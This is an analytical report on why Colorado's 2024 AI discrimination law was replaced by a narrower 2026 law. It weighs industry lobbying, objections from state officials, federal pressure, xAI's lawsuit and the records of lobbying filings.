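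The Colorado Chamber's strongest public warning was about a proposed liability rule that never passed. In Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado Chamber Statement on AI Legislation* (2025), Furman said the rule, proposed in August 2025, would bring "serious harm to Colorado's business climate and competitiveness". In May 2026 the Chamber registered an "amend" position on the replacement bill, but Furman thought the bill was probably as strong as it could be and struck a reasonable balance, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026).

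KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) quotes Saunders, the Colorado Technology Association's president, as saying that the 2026 bill offered start-ups, small businesses and employers a "more workable approach". It also quotes Rodriguez, who points out that Colorado is "still the only state in the country" to have passed such legislation. If being the only state with such a law had been the main deterrent, the new law would not have removed it. The association's support makes more sense if its members cared mainly about how much the law required of them, or thought this was the best deal they could get.

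Supporters of the 2024 law doubted that companies would leave. Titone told the Journal that the threats to relocate were "a scare tactic", PYMNTS reported. Forseth told the Sun in 2025 that Uber and Lyft had also warned, when they came to the Colorado Capitol in 2014, that too much regulation would kill their business model. She said the lack of it was now hurting drivers and customers. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said the requests for more time were really requests for "another year to bring in armies of industry lobbyists" to press for repeal.

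Labour and consumer advocates also argued that accountability could help the industry by increasing trust in AI. The Sun cited a Consumer Reports survey of 2,022 adults in which most were uncomfortable with the use of AI in decisions about matters such as hiring, lending and housing. But the survey did not test whether a law like Colorado's would reassure them, or whether companies would gain customers if it did.

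A company loses almost nothing by threatening to leave, and legislators cannot easily check whether the threat is serious. Titone's suspicion was therefore reasonable, particularly while the companies were asking for changes to the law. It applies less well to the first half of Frizell's claim, because a company that quietly drops Colorado from its list of possible sites is not bargaining.

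## The case that the law had to change whatever industry spent

A third explanation is that the 2024 law would have changed even if no company had hired a lobbyist or threatened to leave. The governor who signed it and the attorney general who had to enforce it both saw serious faults in it, and the federal government wanted it gone. Rodriguez gave part of this explanation when he mentioned the Trump administration at the May 2026 hearing.

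### Doubts from the day of the signing

Some people at the Capitol expected Polis to veto the bill in May 2024, but he signed it. He told reporters he was comfortable with it because there would be ample time to improve it before it took effect, The Colorado Sun reported. In his signing letter, he worried about the effect on an important Colorado industry and warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition. He wanted industry and others to use the time to "fine tune the provisions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

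Polis also pointed to the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination when he explained his reservations, according to JD Supra's *Colorado’s First of its Kind Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*. The Sun noted that the law regulated AI systems regardless of intent.

Redrafting could not fully answer the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Rodriguez had drawn on a Connecticut bill, but that bill failed, reportedly after the state's Democratic governor threatened to veto it, so Colorado went ahead alone.

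On 13 June 2024, less than four weeks after the signing, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez published their letter promising to revise the law. They planned to limit the definition of AI to the riskiest systems and to regulate the developers of those systems instead of the smaller companies that used them. They wanted the attorney general to investigate after something went wrong, rather than have companies disclose risks in advance. A consumer's right of appeal would become a right to complain to the attorney general. They also said they were open to delaying the law so that it would match rules elsewhere.

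The law's sponsor had therefore agreed to narrow it almost two years before he blamed industry money for the narrowing. In one respect the 2026 law protects consumers better than the June 2024 plan would have, because the renter with the score of 41 can still ask the property manager for a human review where that is commercially reasonable. Under the plan, she could only have complained to the state. The 2026 law also covers a broader range of technologies than the 2024 law, as Arnold & Porter point out, although the plan had been to narrow that range.

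### What the attorney general objected to

Weiser's written testimony of 5 May 2025 is the fullest criticism of the law by a state official. He began with how quickly it had passed. Rodriguez was still explaining the bill to a Senate committee on 24 April 2024, and the House passed it two weeks later. Weiser wrote that it needed more reflection and feedback, and he cited the Colorado Privacy Act as an example of a better process. That August he told a conference that nobody had consulted him, though he considered himself an expert in the field. Broadband Breakfast reported that he first discussed the bill with the technology community after Polis had signed it.

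Weiser's main objection was to the duties the law placed on deployers. He argued that more and more ordinary software uses AI, and that it is hard to tell ordinary software and AI apart. An organisation that buys a payroll or admissions package may become a deployer without thinking of itself as an AI user. Weiser suggested that deployers might at first only have to disclose that they used AI in consequential decisions, not carry out costly impact assessments. He thought developers should do the assessments, because they build products for expected uses and can foresee where discrimination might arise.

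He was also worried about his own office. He wrote that the obligations on deployers would create "a massive enforcement challenge" even under Rodriguez's amending bill. If 5,000 Colorado organisations each used three covered systems and every system needed an annual assessment, they would produce 15,000 documents a year, and the attorney general would have to decide which to examine.

Weiser asked for a year's delay because he feared that acting too early would have unintended consequences and put Colorado at a competitive disadvantage. His criticism is harder to dismiss as a favour to the industry because he accepted state regulation of AI in general. He told the senators that Congress had failed to lead, which left states with a "second best strategy", and he led a bipartisan group of state attorneys general against a proposed federal moratorium on state AI rules.

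### Schools and hospitals

Many deployers were not technology companies. Arnold & Porter reported that Polis's work group included school districts and hospitals, but did not record what either wanted. Goodland reported that schools and colleges were worried about the cost.

A school district with 400 employees was too large for the small-deployer exemption. If it used software to rank applicants for a selective programme, it would have needed a written risk management programme, yearly impact assessments and an annual check for discrimination, which would have been the expensive requirements. It would also have had to explain rejections and offer an appeal. A district cannot raise its prices to cover the cost. Weiser probably had bodies like this in mind when he wrote that many deployers were "unprepared for such a requirement".

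The 2024 law would have required hospitals to assess software that substantially influenced who got treatment. Hospitals probably objected to the paperwork and notices for clinical software, but this is an inference, and the best clue is the wide exemption they received in the 2026 law.

These objections are more independent of the technology industry than anything else in the case against the law. Schools and hospitals buy software, and their interests conflict with those of the companies that sell it over who should be responsible for it. They had good reason to want lighter duties for deployers but little reason to want them for developers, since a hospital that knows less about how a program was tested takes a bigger risk in using it.

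### The executive order of December 2025

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set out a national policy on AI and criticised Colorado's law by name. He accused the law of forcing AI models "to produce false results" to avoid affecting protected groups differently (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

The accusation rests on a real statistical problem. Suppose a screening score accurately predicts missed rent, and applicants under 25 miss rent twice as often as applicants over 40. The score will then reject a larger share of the younger group. A developer who fears an age discrimination claim could adjust the scores until both groups pass at the same rate, but a score of 60 would then no longer mean the same risk for a young applicant as for an older one, a result the administration calls false.

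However, a gap in refusal rates did not in itself breach the 2024 law. The Justice Department later argued that deployers would still adjust their systems to remove disparities, because they had to assess and correct the risk of unlawful treatment before any court had found it unlawful. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes the passage. The argument is plausible for a cautious company, but a company could also protect itself without changing its scores, by carrying out the duties that earned it the presumption of reasonable care.

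The order relied on federal agencies because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and attempts to override state AI rules through Congress had failed. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws by 11 March 2026. The Commerce Department had still not published its list in late April. The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain how federal law applies when developers change a model's output to meet a state's requirements.

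### xAI's constitutional claims

xAI, the California company that makes the chatbot Grok, filed the first lawsuit against the 2024 law on 9 April 2026, suing Weiser in federal court in Denver. The company has no offices in Colorado. It argued that Grok counted as a high-risk system because recruiters could use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers could use it in underwriting. Each violation could cost xAI $20,000. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) relies on four parts of the Constitution.

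xAI argued that the law violated the First Amendment because Grok's answers are the company's speech and Colorado was forcing it to change them to suit the state's views, "racial justice in particular". Compliance would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The argument is stronger for an essay Grok writes about history than for a score a landlord uses to reject a tenant, and the 2024 law dealt mainly with decisions like the landlord's.

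xAI's claim under the Commerce Clause concerned the law's reach outside Colorado. Courts read that clause as limiting a state's power to regulate business outside its borders or to burden interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies. xAI said the law applied wherever a single Colorado resident was affected, even if the developer, the deployer and the decision were all elsewhere. But xAI also said in its complaint that the law covered developers and deployers that do business in Colorado, and that xAI was one of them, with many registered users in the state.

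The company also argued that the law was too vague to satisfy due process, because it did not adequately define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and left the attorney general to define them by rule. Finally, xAI argued that the law violated equal protection, because its exception for efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination meant that Colorado was banning discrimination it disliked while permitting the kind it favoured.

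xAI's lawyers made good use of the state's own officials. They quoted Polis's signing letter, the June 2024 letter and Weiser's remark that the law was "really problematic", and concluded that both men had acknowledged it was "fundamentally flawed". In the remarks quoted, however, Polis and Weiser were talking about innovation, cost and haste. Neither said that the law was unconstitutional.

### The Justice Department joins, and enforcement stops

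On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the suit on xAI's side. It had never intervened in a case against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The judge agreed the same day, but this doesn't show what he thought of the case, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an unconditional right to join an equal protection case once its attorney general certifies that the case is important to the public.

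The department made two equal protection arguments and left the other constitutional claims to xAI. It argued that the law compelled discrimination, because companies would have to take account of race and sex to avoid unintended disparities, and that the diversity exception authorised discrimination. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said in the press release (Justice Department, 2026) that states may not make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

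Weiser did not defend the law at this stage. On the day the department intervened, he and xAI jointly asked the court to suspend the case and temporarily stop enforcement, and the federal government joined a revised request. All three noted that legislators might soon replace the law, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported.

Cyrus Chung, a federal magistrate judge, granted the request on 27 April. His *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) gave xAI 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on enforcement while the case continues. Until 14 days after the court rules on that request, the attorney general may not enforce the law against any violation or open an investigation into one. Cooper and colleagues describe this as an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI, but the order's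 wording does not limit it to that company.

The pause also covers the 2026 law, because the order applies to any law passed in the 2026 session to replace the 2024 law. If Weiser's office adopted its rules on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January to file. If the court then ruled on 1 March, the attorney general could not act against a landlord who had failed to explain a refusal in February, even though the law had been in effect since 1 January.

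The case has barely moved since. The docket to mid-November 2026 shows a lawyer's withdrawal in October and no motion for an injunction, which is consistent with a deadline that depends on the final rules. Weiser's office proposed the rules on 11 August, held a hearing on 26 October and must adopt them before 1 January, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The court's order binds the office, but Crenshaw objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that a statement like this does not.

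No court has decided whether the 2024 law was constitutional, and xAI's record in other states gives no reason to assume it would have won in Colorado. A federal court in California refused to suspend that state's law on disclosing AI training data, and xAI appealed. In September 2026, a Minnesota court refused to suspend a ban on software that generates fake nude images, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The Minnesota decision is weaker evidence about Colorado, because the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the absence of irreparable harm.

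### Washington's objection to the 2026 law

Replacing the law did not satisfy the federal government. On 1 July 2026 the FTC issued a draft policy under the December executive order, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites Colorado's new law as one reason a company might steer its model's output away from what users expect. The agency argues that this may violate the federal ban on deceiving consumers, even if the company is trying to obey a state law.

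The specific complaint is that developers can still be liable when customers' use of their products leads to discrimination, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*. The FTC said the new version "poses many of the same concerns" as the old one and suggested that federal law might override it, Arnold & Porter reports.

This reads a lot into the 2026 law, which creates no new discrimination claim and limits a developer's liability to its own share of the fault. The FTC also concedes that a company may avoid deceiving anyone by being truthful about what its model is designed to do. If a seller of tenant-screening software told landlords that it had adjusted the scores to reduce disparities, the conflict between state and federal law would largely disappear.

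Civil liberties groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to withdraw its AI policy proposal. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

### Whether these pressures were enough

The federal pressure came too late to explain what happened in 2025. Rodriguez's amending bill failed seven months before the executive order and eleven months before xAI sued. The August deal collapsed over liability. Colorado officials knew in 2025 that Congress might block state AI laws, since Weiser was campaigning against the idea, but that threat had little to do with the clauses that caused the two bills to fail.

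The lawsuit also cannot explain most of what the 2026 law leaves out. Bloomberg Government reported that the draft Polis released in March, weeks before xAI sued, had already dropped the requirements for bias audits and detailed mitigation plans. The draft also made developers liable for discrimination when customers used their products as designed, the provision the FTC now attacks. Legislators who mainly wanted to please the federal government would probably have removed it. The executive order is a more plausible influence because it came while the work group was negotiating, but the group worked largely in private, so the order's influence is hard to confirm. The suit's clearest effect was to weaken Rodriguez's bargaining position by suspending enforcement.

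These pressures are also hard to separate from industry. xAI is an AI developer, and suing a state is another way for a company to spend money against a law. NetChoice, the trade group that had opposed Rodriguez's August bill, publicly supported the suit. The Justice Department had its own motive, since the president had singled out Colorado four months earlier, but it joined a case that a company had started.

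Polis's and Weiser's doubts came partly from industry. The day before Polis signed the 2024 law, the Colorado Technology Association sent him a letter calling the process "rushed", the same complaint Weiser made a year later. Polis also influenced the industry. In AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), sent a week after the signing, a group of trade associations thanked him for his concerns and repeated some of his wording. Three weeks later, the June letter passed on companies' warnings, so the governor's and the industry's matching views should not count as two separate findings.

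Some technology companies supported the law more strongly than the governor did. Workday, which sells software for managing employees, congratulated Polis on signing it and called it "a critical first step", though it agreed the law could be improved. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the bill grew out of model legislation written by a human resources technology company. Workday told the Sun it had worked with legislators in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado.

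The legislature would very likely have revised the law in some way even without a lobbying campaign, because the governor wanted changes, Attorney General Weiser doubted he could enforce it and school districts could not easily pay for it. But the officials' criticisms called for a different law from the one that passed. Weiser wanted to relieve deployers and thought a reasonable duty on developers would focus on "appropriate testing and oversight". The June 2024 letter also proposed concentrating the law on developers. The 2026 law relieves deployers, as Weiser and the letter had proposed, but it does not require developers to test their systems for discrimination.

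## What the lobbying records show

Rodriguez's explanation is about money, and Colorado's lobbying records allow only a limited check of it. They show who hired lobbyists to work on the 2024 law and on the bills to change it, but not how much anyone spent on those bills. No public figure for that spending exists.

### What lobbyists have to report

Anyone paid to lobby Colorado's legislature must register with the secretary of state and file a report every month. Lobbyists and lobbying firms file these reports, not their clients. According to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Lobbying Guidance Manual* (2020), lobbyists report their income from each client in one part and the bills they worked on, with each client's position, in another.

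Suppose a software company pays a lobbyist $6,000 for April, and her report for that client lists twelve bills, one of them about AI. She may have worked on the AI bill all month or made a single phone call about it. Dividing her fee equally would assign $500 to the AI bill, but nothing in her report supports an equal division.

The state's data files do not link lobbying money to specific bills. The Colorado Secretary of State's file of lobbyists' expenses (2025) gives the amount, date and purpose of each payment but no bill number. The office's client file lists neither bills nor income.

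Even one client's total lobbying spending is uncertain. A lobbying firm reports what its clients pay it, and each lobbyist it employs reports what the firm pays them, so adding up all the reports would count some money twice. Employees who lobby as only part of their job have to estimate how much of their salary to report.

A client's registered position on a bill can be supporting, opposing, amending or monitoring. Amending means the client wants the bill changed, in any direction. Monitoring means the client is paying a lobbyist to follow the bill but has not told her to argue for or against it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Lobbyist Transparency Act* (2019) tightened the state's rules, and since January 2020 lobbyists have had to report a new position within 72 hours while the legislature is in session.

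Enforcement was weak before that reform. The Colorado Sun (2019) reported that the secretary of state's office did not check whether lobbyists' filings disclosed everything they should, and that the reform bill contained no new enforcement requirements. The newspaper estimated that clients had spent $138 million on lobbying over four and a half years, but warned that inconsistent filings made the total hard to trust.

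The rules also leave out some influential people. A founder who only testifies at a hearing doesn't have to register, and an unpaid volunteer doesn't have to file reports. State officials are mostly exempt too, although each department names one employee to report its lobbying. One filing on the 2024 law, from Weiser's department, lists "n/a" instead of a position. In April 2026 the Senate voted 30-4 for a bill, described in the Colorado General Assembly's *Lobbyist Regulation* (2026), that would require departments and the governor's lobbyists to state their positions. Without such a rule, readers can learn little from the lobbying records about two of the 2024 law's most important critics, the governor and the attorney general.

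### Who lobbied on the 2024 law

FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, a page on a bill-tracking website, reproduces the lobbying filings on the 2024 law. It has more than 230 rows but far fewer clients. AdventHealth, a hospital company, appears in seven rows, one for the lobbying firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck and six for individual lobbyists. One of the six wrote the name as "Advent Health", so a count of distinct names would list the company as two clients.

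A change of position also adds rows. Dennis Dougherty, the Colorado AFL-CIO's lobbyist, has three rows because the federation opposed the bill on 12 April, asked for amendments on 4 May and was only monitoring it by 6 May.

Merging these duplicates leaves 89 clients outside state government. The table uses each client's latest position. When a client's lobbyists had different positions, it uses the more active position. Amazon, for example, counts as amending because one of its lobbyists wanted changes while two others were monitoring.

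| Type of client | Supporting | Amending | Monitoring | Opposing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 0 | 14 | 3 | 2 | 19 |
| Insurance | 0 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 14 |
| Health care | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Chambers and general business groups | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Telecoms and cable | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Unions | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Others | 1 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 23 |
| All | 1 | 45 | 33 | 10 | 89 |

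Technology was the largest group but made up only about a fifth of the clients, even on a broad definition that includes Uber, Instacart and the alarm company ADT. Adding telephone and cable companies brings the share to 29%. Insurers and health care organisations together outnumbered technology clients, 25 to 19. They had their own reasons to lobby, since the law covered decisions about insurance and medical care.

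Consumer Reports was the only client registered in support of the bill. Civil-rights groups and unions also lobbied on it. The ACLU of Colorado wanted amendments. Four of the five unions first registered as opponents, but only one of them, which represents train crews, still opposed the bill at the end. Lobbyists do not have to report why a client opposes a bill, so the filings do not show whether the unions thought this one was too weak or opposed it for some other reason.

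Almost no one registered in support, but this does not mean almost everyone was hostile. Google and the ACLU both registered as "amending", though they probably wanted different amendments. TikTok and AARP, which represents older Americans, both registered as "monitoring".

Six of the ten opponents were chambers of commerce or similar business groups, and two were technology trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The other two were the train crews' union and an insurers' association. None was an individual company. Verizon began as an opponent but had changed its position to amending by 1 May.

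A company can oppose a bill without registering its opposition. Colorado's disclosure law, reproduced in the Colorado Secretary of State's *C.R.S. Title 24 Government*, does not require a trade group that hires a lobbyist to name its members or donors. A company that pays dues to a group opposing a bill can therefore register its own position as "amending", or not register at all. Tesla, Elon Musk's car company, is on the 2024 list. Palantir, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not, although a trade group might have lobbied for any of them.

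Three rows list the client opposing the bill as the "Trimpa Group", which is itself a lobbying firm. Lobbyists who work as subcontractors sometimes name the firm that pays them rather than the organisation they represent. On the day these three registered, Trimpa was opposing the bill for both Verizon and the insurers' association, so the records don't show which of the two the subcontractors were working for.

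The dates also make some positions hard to interpret. Tesla, the insurer Cigna and the AFL-CIO all changed their positions from amending to monitoring on 6 May, two days after a House committee amended the bill. State guidance tells lobbyists to update a client's position once an amendment passes or fails, so a client may have stopped asking for changes because it got them or because it gave up. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's opposition dates from 24 May, a week after Polis signed the law.

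### More clients in 2025, but not many more

FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* lists 92 clients outside state government on Senate Bill 25-318, Rodriguez's first bill to amend the law. That was three more than in 2024, and a wave of technology lobbying after the law passed should have produced a much larger increase. Of the 92 clients, 45 were listed as amending, 39 as monitoring, 7 as opposing and 1, Cigna, as supporting.

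About 15 of the 92 clients were technology companies or their trade groups, fewer than the year before. Google, Amazon and Salesforce remained on the list, IBM and Intuit joined it, and Microsoft, Meta and Uber dropped off. Palantir was absent in both years. About a dozen clients were towns, counties, schools, public universities, police groups and other public bodies. Two of these, the Colorado Rural Schools Alliance and Metropolitan State University of Denver, wanted amendments. This fits the complaint that the law imposed duties on many organisations that did not think of themselves as part of the AI business.

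A long client list can also come from routine paperwork. Bent County, in rural south-eastern Colorado, has eight rows, one more than AdventHealth had in 2024. The same two firms and six individuals registered on 2 May 2025 for Bent County, IBM and a cinema owners' association, in each case to monitor the bill. They may have added it to the bills they were following for all their clients. The Colorado Apartment Association, the rural schools and the county sheriffs registered on 6 May, too late to affect the bill, which the committee had killed the day before.

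The seven opponents had different interests. They included the Colorado Technology Association, T-Mobile, Verizon and two business groups, but also the Colorado Association of Chiefs of Police and the Colorado Plaintiff Employment Lawyers Association, whose members sue employers. The employment lawyers had an obvious reason to oppose a bill that removed the duty of reasonable care, while the technology association thought the bill did not go far enough. The total of seven therefore doesn't show how much of the opposition came from industry.

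Clients' registered positions do not always match what they say in public. The Colorado General Assembly recorded the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce testifying against the bill on 5 May, but the chamber's lobbyists had registered its position as "amending." An "amending" registration is therefore not enough to class a client as a moderate.

### The 150 lobbyists of August 2025

More than 100 companies and organisations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to shape Rodriguez's bill in the special session of August 2025, according to an analysis of state records in Axios' *Big Tech wins in delay of Colorado's AI transparency bill* (2025), quoted by Simon. Amazon, large health care companies and TechNet were among those with more than one lobbyist.

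Other writers turned this into a count of technology lobbyists. Bzdek wrote that the technology industry had hired all 150. Simon quoted the Axios sentence correctly, but later in the same article he wrote that the industry had mobilised more than 150 lobbyists. Out Front Magazine was more careful, writing that "many" of them came from large technology companies, but it described them all as pressing for delays and revisions.

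The filings contradict the first two versions and part of the third. FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems*, a partial list from the session, has 23 clients. Three supported Rodriguez's bill: the AFL-CIO, the ACLU of Colorado and COLOR, a Latina reproductive-rights organisation. Fourteen wanted amendments, six were monitoring the bill and none had registered as opposing it. The clients also include the state's associations of towns and counties, mental health providers, mortgage lenders and United Airlines. Technology companies were plainly important in August, but the 150 lobbyists said to have defeated the bill include some who lobbied for it.

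The number of people may also have been below 150. Colorado law treats a lobbying firm as a lobbyist, so a count that included both firms and their employees would be too high. It is unclear from the Axios sentence that Simon quotes whether the count included firms.

The same lists show labour and civil-rights groups moving towards support. The AFL-CIO initially opposed the original bill in April 2024 but supported Rodriguez's rewrite in August 2025. The ACLU went from seeking amendments to supporting. The joint liability in the August bill may explain the change. By then, technology groups were lobbying against an organised coalition.

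### Testimony on the 2026 law

The comparison with 2026 is rougher because it relies on testimony instead of lobbying filings. A company that is only monitoring a bill has no reason to testify, while private citizens can testify without registering as lobbyists.

Even so, the two hearings differed sharply. On 5 May 2025, the business groups either opposed Rodriguez's amending bill or asked for changes to it, the AFL-CIO was neutral, and nobody spoke in support.

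Exactly a year later, 12 witnesses supported the replacement bill, 10 asked for amendments and the work group's facilitator was neutral, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). The supporters included two people from the technology association, as well as the ACLU, the state teachers' union, the hospital association and advocates for disabled people.

Requests for amendments now came mainly from labor, consumer and other advocates rather than from business. Three of the ten witnesses represented business: the Colorado Chamber, credit-data companies and the American Innovators Network, an industry group. Six spoke for unions, consumers, women, workers' rights or technology research, and one spoke for himself. Consumer Reports, the only registered supporter of the 2024 law, also asked for changes.

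Industry groups had become more satisfied with the bill and several consumer and labour groups less satisfied, though the ACLU and the disability advocates still supported it. The testimony does not show how much money was spent to reach this outcome.

### How large the effort was

Colorado's lobbyists earned a record $69.6 million in the fiscal year from July 2023 to June 2024, according to Axios' *Lobbying spending hits new record*. That year includes the four weeks in which the 2024 law went through the legislature, but the total covers lobbying on every subject, from air quality to housing. A special session on property taxes also raised the total. Spending had more than doubled over the previous decade, so lobbying was growing long before Rodriguez introduced an AI bill.

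Even the biggest spenders' totals give no sign that clients spend very large sums on any single bill. The Colorado Oil and Gas Association and the environmental group Conservation Colorado each spent more than $100,000 in the year. A client that spent $100,000 and lobbied on fifty bills would average $2,000 a bill, though it might have spent half the money on the one it cared about most. The bankers' and hospital associations, which both lobbied on the AI law, each registered more than 2,000 positions during the session. Those totals probably count each lobbyist's filing separately, but they still show that AI was a small part of the associations' work.

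If the new Capitol wing Rodriguez joked about would cost tens of millions of dollars, lobbying on AI alone probably didn't reach that amount, which would be a large share of the spending on lobbying for all subjects in a typical year. His comparison is more plausible if he was also counting advertising, political donations or the companies' national campaigns.

The number of clients is a better guide to the scale of lobbying than the money. In spring 2026, more than 200 companies and organisations had lobbyists tracking a bill on worker safety, according to Axios' *The most lobbied bills at the Colorado Capitol this session* (2026). Nine other bills had more than 100 each. The list could not have included the replacement AI bill, which appeared after Axios published it.

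By that standard, the August 2025 bill attracted heavy lobbying, particularly for a session that lasted less than a week. But it had no more lobbying clients than the ten most heavily lobbied bills of the following spring, and about half as many as the worker safety bill. The original 2024 law, with 89 clients, would not have ranked among those ten.

Client counts don't measure how much each client lobbied. A rural county that pays a firm to watch the bill counts the same as Google, which had four entries on the 2024 law. The list would look much the same if five technology companies had paid for nearly all the active lobbying and eighty other clients had only monitored the bill. The counts therefore can't rule out that technology companies dominated the spending, though they do show that a large share of the clients came from outside the industry.

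### Money that is not lobbying

Companies can also pay for advertisements, donate to candidates or fund political committees. Rodriguez spoke of money spent to influence AI policy, which could include all of these. The lobbying records cover only a little of that money.

The lobbying records partly cover advertising. Lobbyists must disclose payments to newspapers, broadcasters and other media for advertisements connected with their lobbying, including those their employers arranged. The state's expense file marks these payments but does not list a bill number. An advertisement attacking the AI law would appear as a sum paid to a newspaper or television station, and a reader would have to infer its subject from the stated purpose.

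Political committees are exempt from the lobbying disclosure rules. They and the candidates they support file campaign finance reports instead, which show who gave money to whom but not which bill a donor had in mind. In his quoted remarks, Rodriguez does not connect the money to any donation, advertisement or committee. It is unclear how much AI companies and their committees spent on Colorado politics in 2025 and 2026, or whether any of that spending concerned this law.

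Even a complete list of donations would be hard to interpret. Researchers usually look for the influence of money by comparing the votes of legislators who received it with those of legislators who did not. The Senate passed the 2026 law 34-1, so there is almost no difference in votes to compare. Donations might have mattered earlier, when legislators were deciding which clauses to fight for, but much of that bargaining took place in private. A political committee can also influence legislators before it spends anything, if they expect it to pay for attacks on them at the next election.

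## What business groups asked for and what they got

A group that met in private wrote most of the 2026 law, so lobbyists could have shaped it in ways that would not appear in their filings. But business groups put many of their demands in writing in 2024 and 2025, so readers can compare those demands with what the legislature passed.

### How the work group came about

Polis's first attempt at a compromise was a 26-member task force, chaired by Rodriguez, that included lobbyists and four legislators. Between August 2024 and January 2025 it heard from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, and from civil-rights and consumer groups. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) lists the questions on which members firmly disagreed, including whether to keep the duty of care, which small deployers to exempt, what right of appeal consumers should have, and whether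 a company should get time to fix a violation before the attorney general sued. The task force made no substantive recommendation on any of these questions.

In October 2025, two months after the August deal collapsed, Polis tried again with a smaller group. According to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group* (2025), it had 19 voting and two non-voting members, none of them legislators or lobbyists. Only five people from the task force returned. The Denver Post counted 18 members in three blocs: companies that develop AI, companies and agencies that use it, and labour and advocacy groups. The Post's summary, reprinted in the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *In the News* (2025), adds that the Chamber had proposed a similar format with a mediator in August. Loren Furman, the Chamber's president and one of the five returning members, told The Gazette that she had suggested a professional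 facilitator a year earlier.

The Chamber therefore influenced the process before drafting began. Two of the three blocs built or used AI systems, although the users included school districts and hospitals as well as businesses.

StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state’s 2024 law* quotes a statement in which Titone wrote that no legislators took part in the private meetings "by design because of open meeting laws". Polis said that leaving out elected officials would let the people who knew the issue best develop a framework. Privacy also makes it easier for members to concede a point without angering their own side, but it means outsiders can't tell which member asked for which clause.

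Lobbyists were excluded, but organisations that employ them still took part. Furman and the Colorado Technology Association had seats. Liz Peetz, Comcast's vice president for government and community affairs, was "very involved in negotiations" on the bill, according to The Sum & Substance's *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups* (2026). Members from the other side included Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado and Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project, an advocacy group.

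The work group released its draft on 17 March 2026, and Polis announced that its members had agreed unanimously. Coltrain and Klamann reported in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* that nearly every member had voted for the draft with "targeted revisions", meaning that they still wanted changes. Adam Burrows, co-founder of Range Ventures, was one of the few who voted for the draft as it stood. The members had postponed the final vote several times, partly because they could not agree on whether to exempt hospitals and insurers completely. Talks went on so late the night before the announcement that Furman suggested another delay.

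### From the draft to the bill

*Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, called the draft a "near-total rewrite" of the 2024 law. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) describes a draft that already had the main features of the 2026 law, including the thirty-day explanation, the limited right to human review and the division of fault between developer and deployer. Rodriguez made much smaller changes to the draft in the bill he introduced six weeks later, which kept these features.

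Rodriguez's bill departed from the draft mainly on the right to cure, a period in which a company can correct a violation before the attorney general sues. The bill shortened this period from ninety days to sixty, and Rodriguez added an expiry date so that companies would not have what he called an indefinite get-out-of-jail card. The right ends on 1 January 2030, three years after the law takes effect.

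Suppose the property manager refuses the renter who scored 41 and never sends her an explanation, and the attorney general notifies the manager of the violation on 1 March 2027. The manager has until 30 April to correct it, whereas the draft would have allowed until 30 May. If this happens in 2030, the attorney general can sue at once.

Under the signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's Senate Bill 26-189, the attorney general has to offer the sixty-day cure period only if he thinks a cure is possible, and he need not offer it to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. From January 2028 he must report each year how many companies received a cure period and how many failed to use it. That duty expires along with the right to cure, so legislators will get only two reports.

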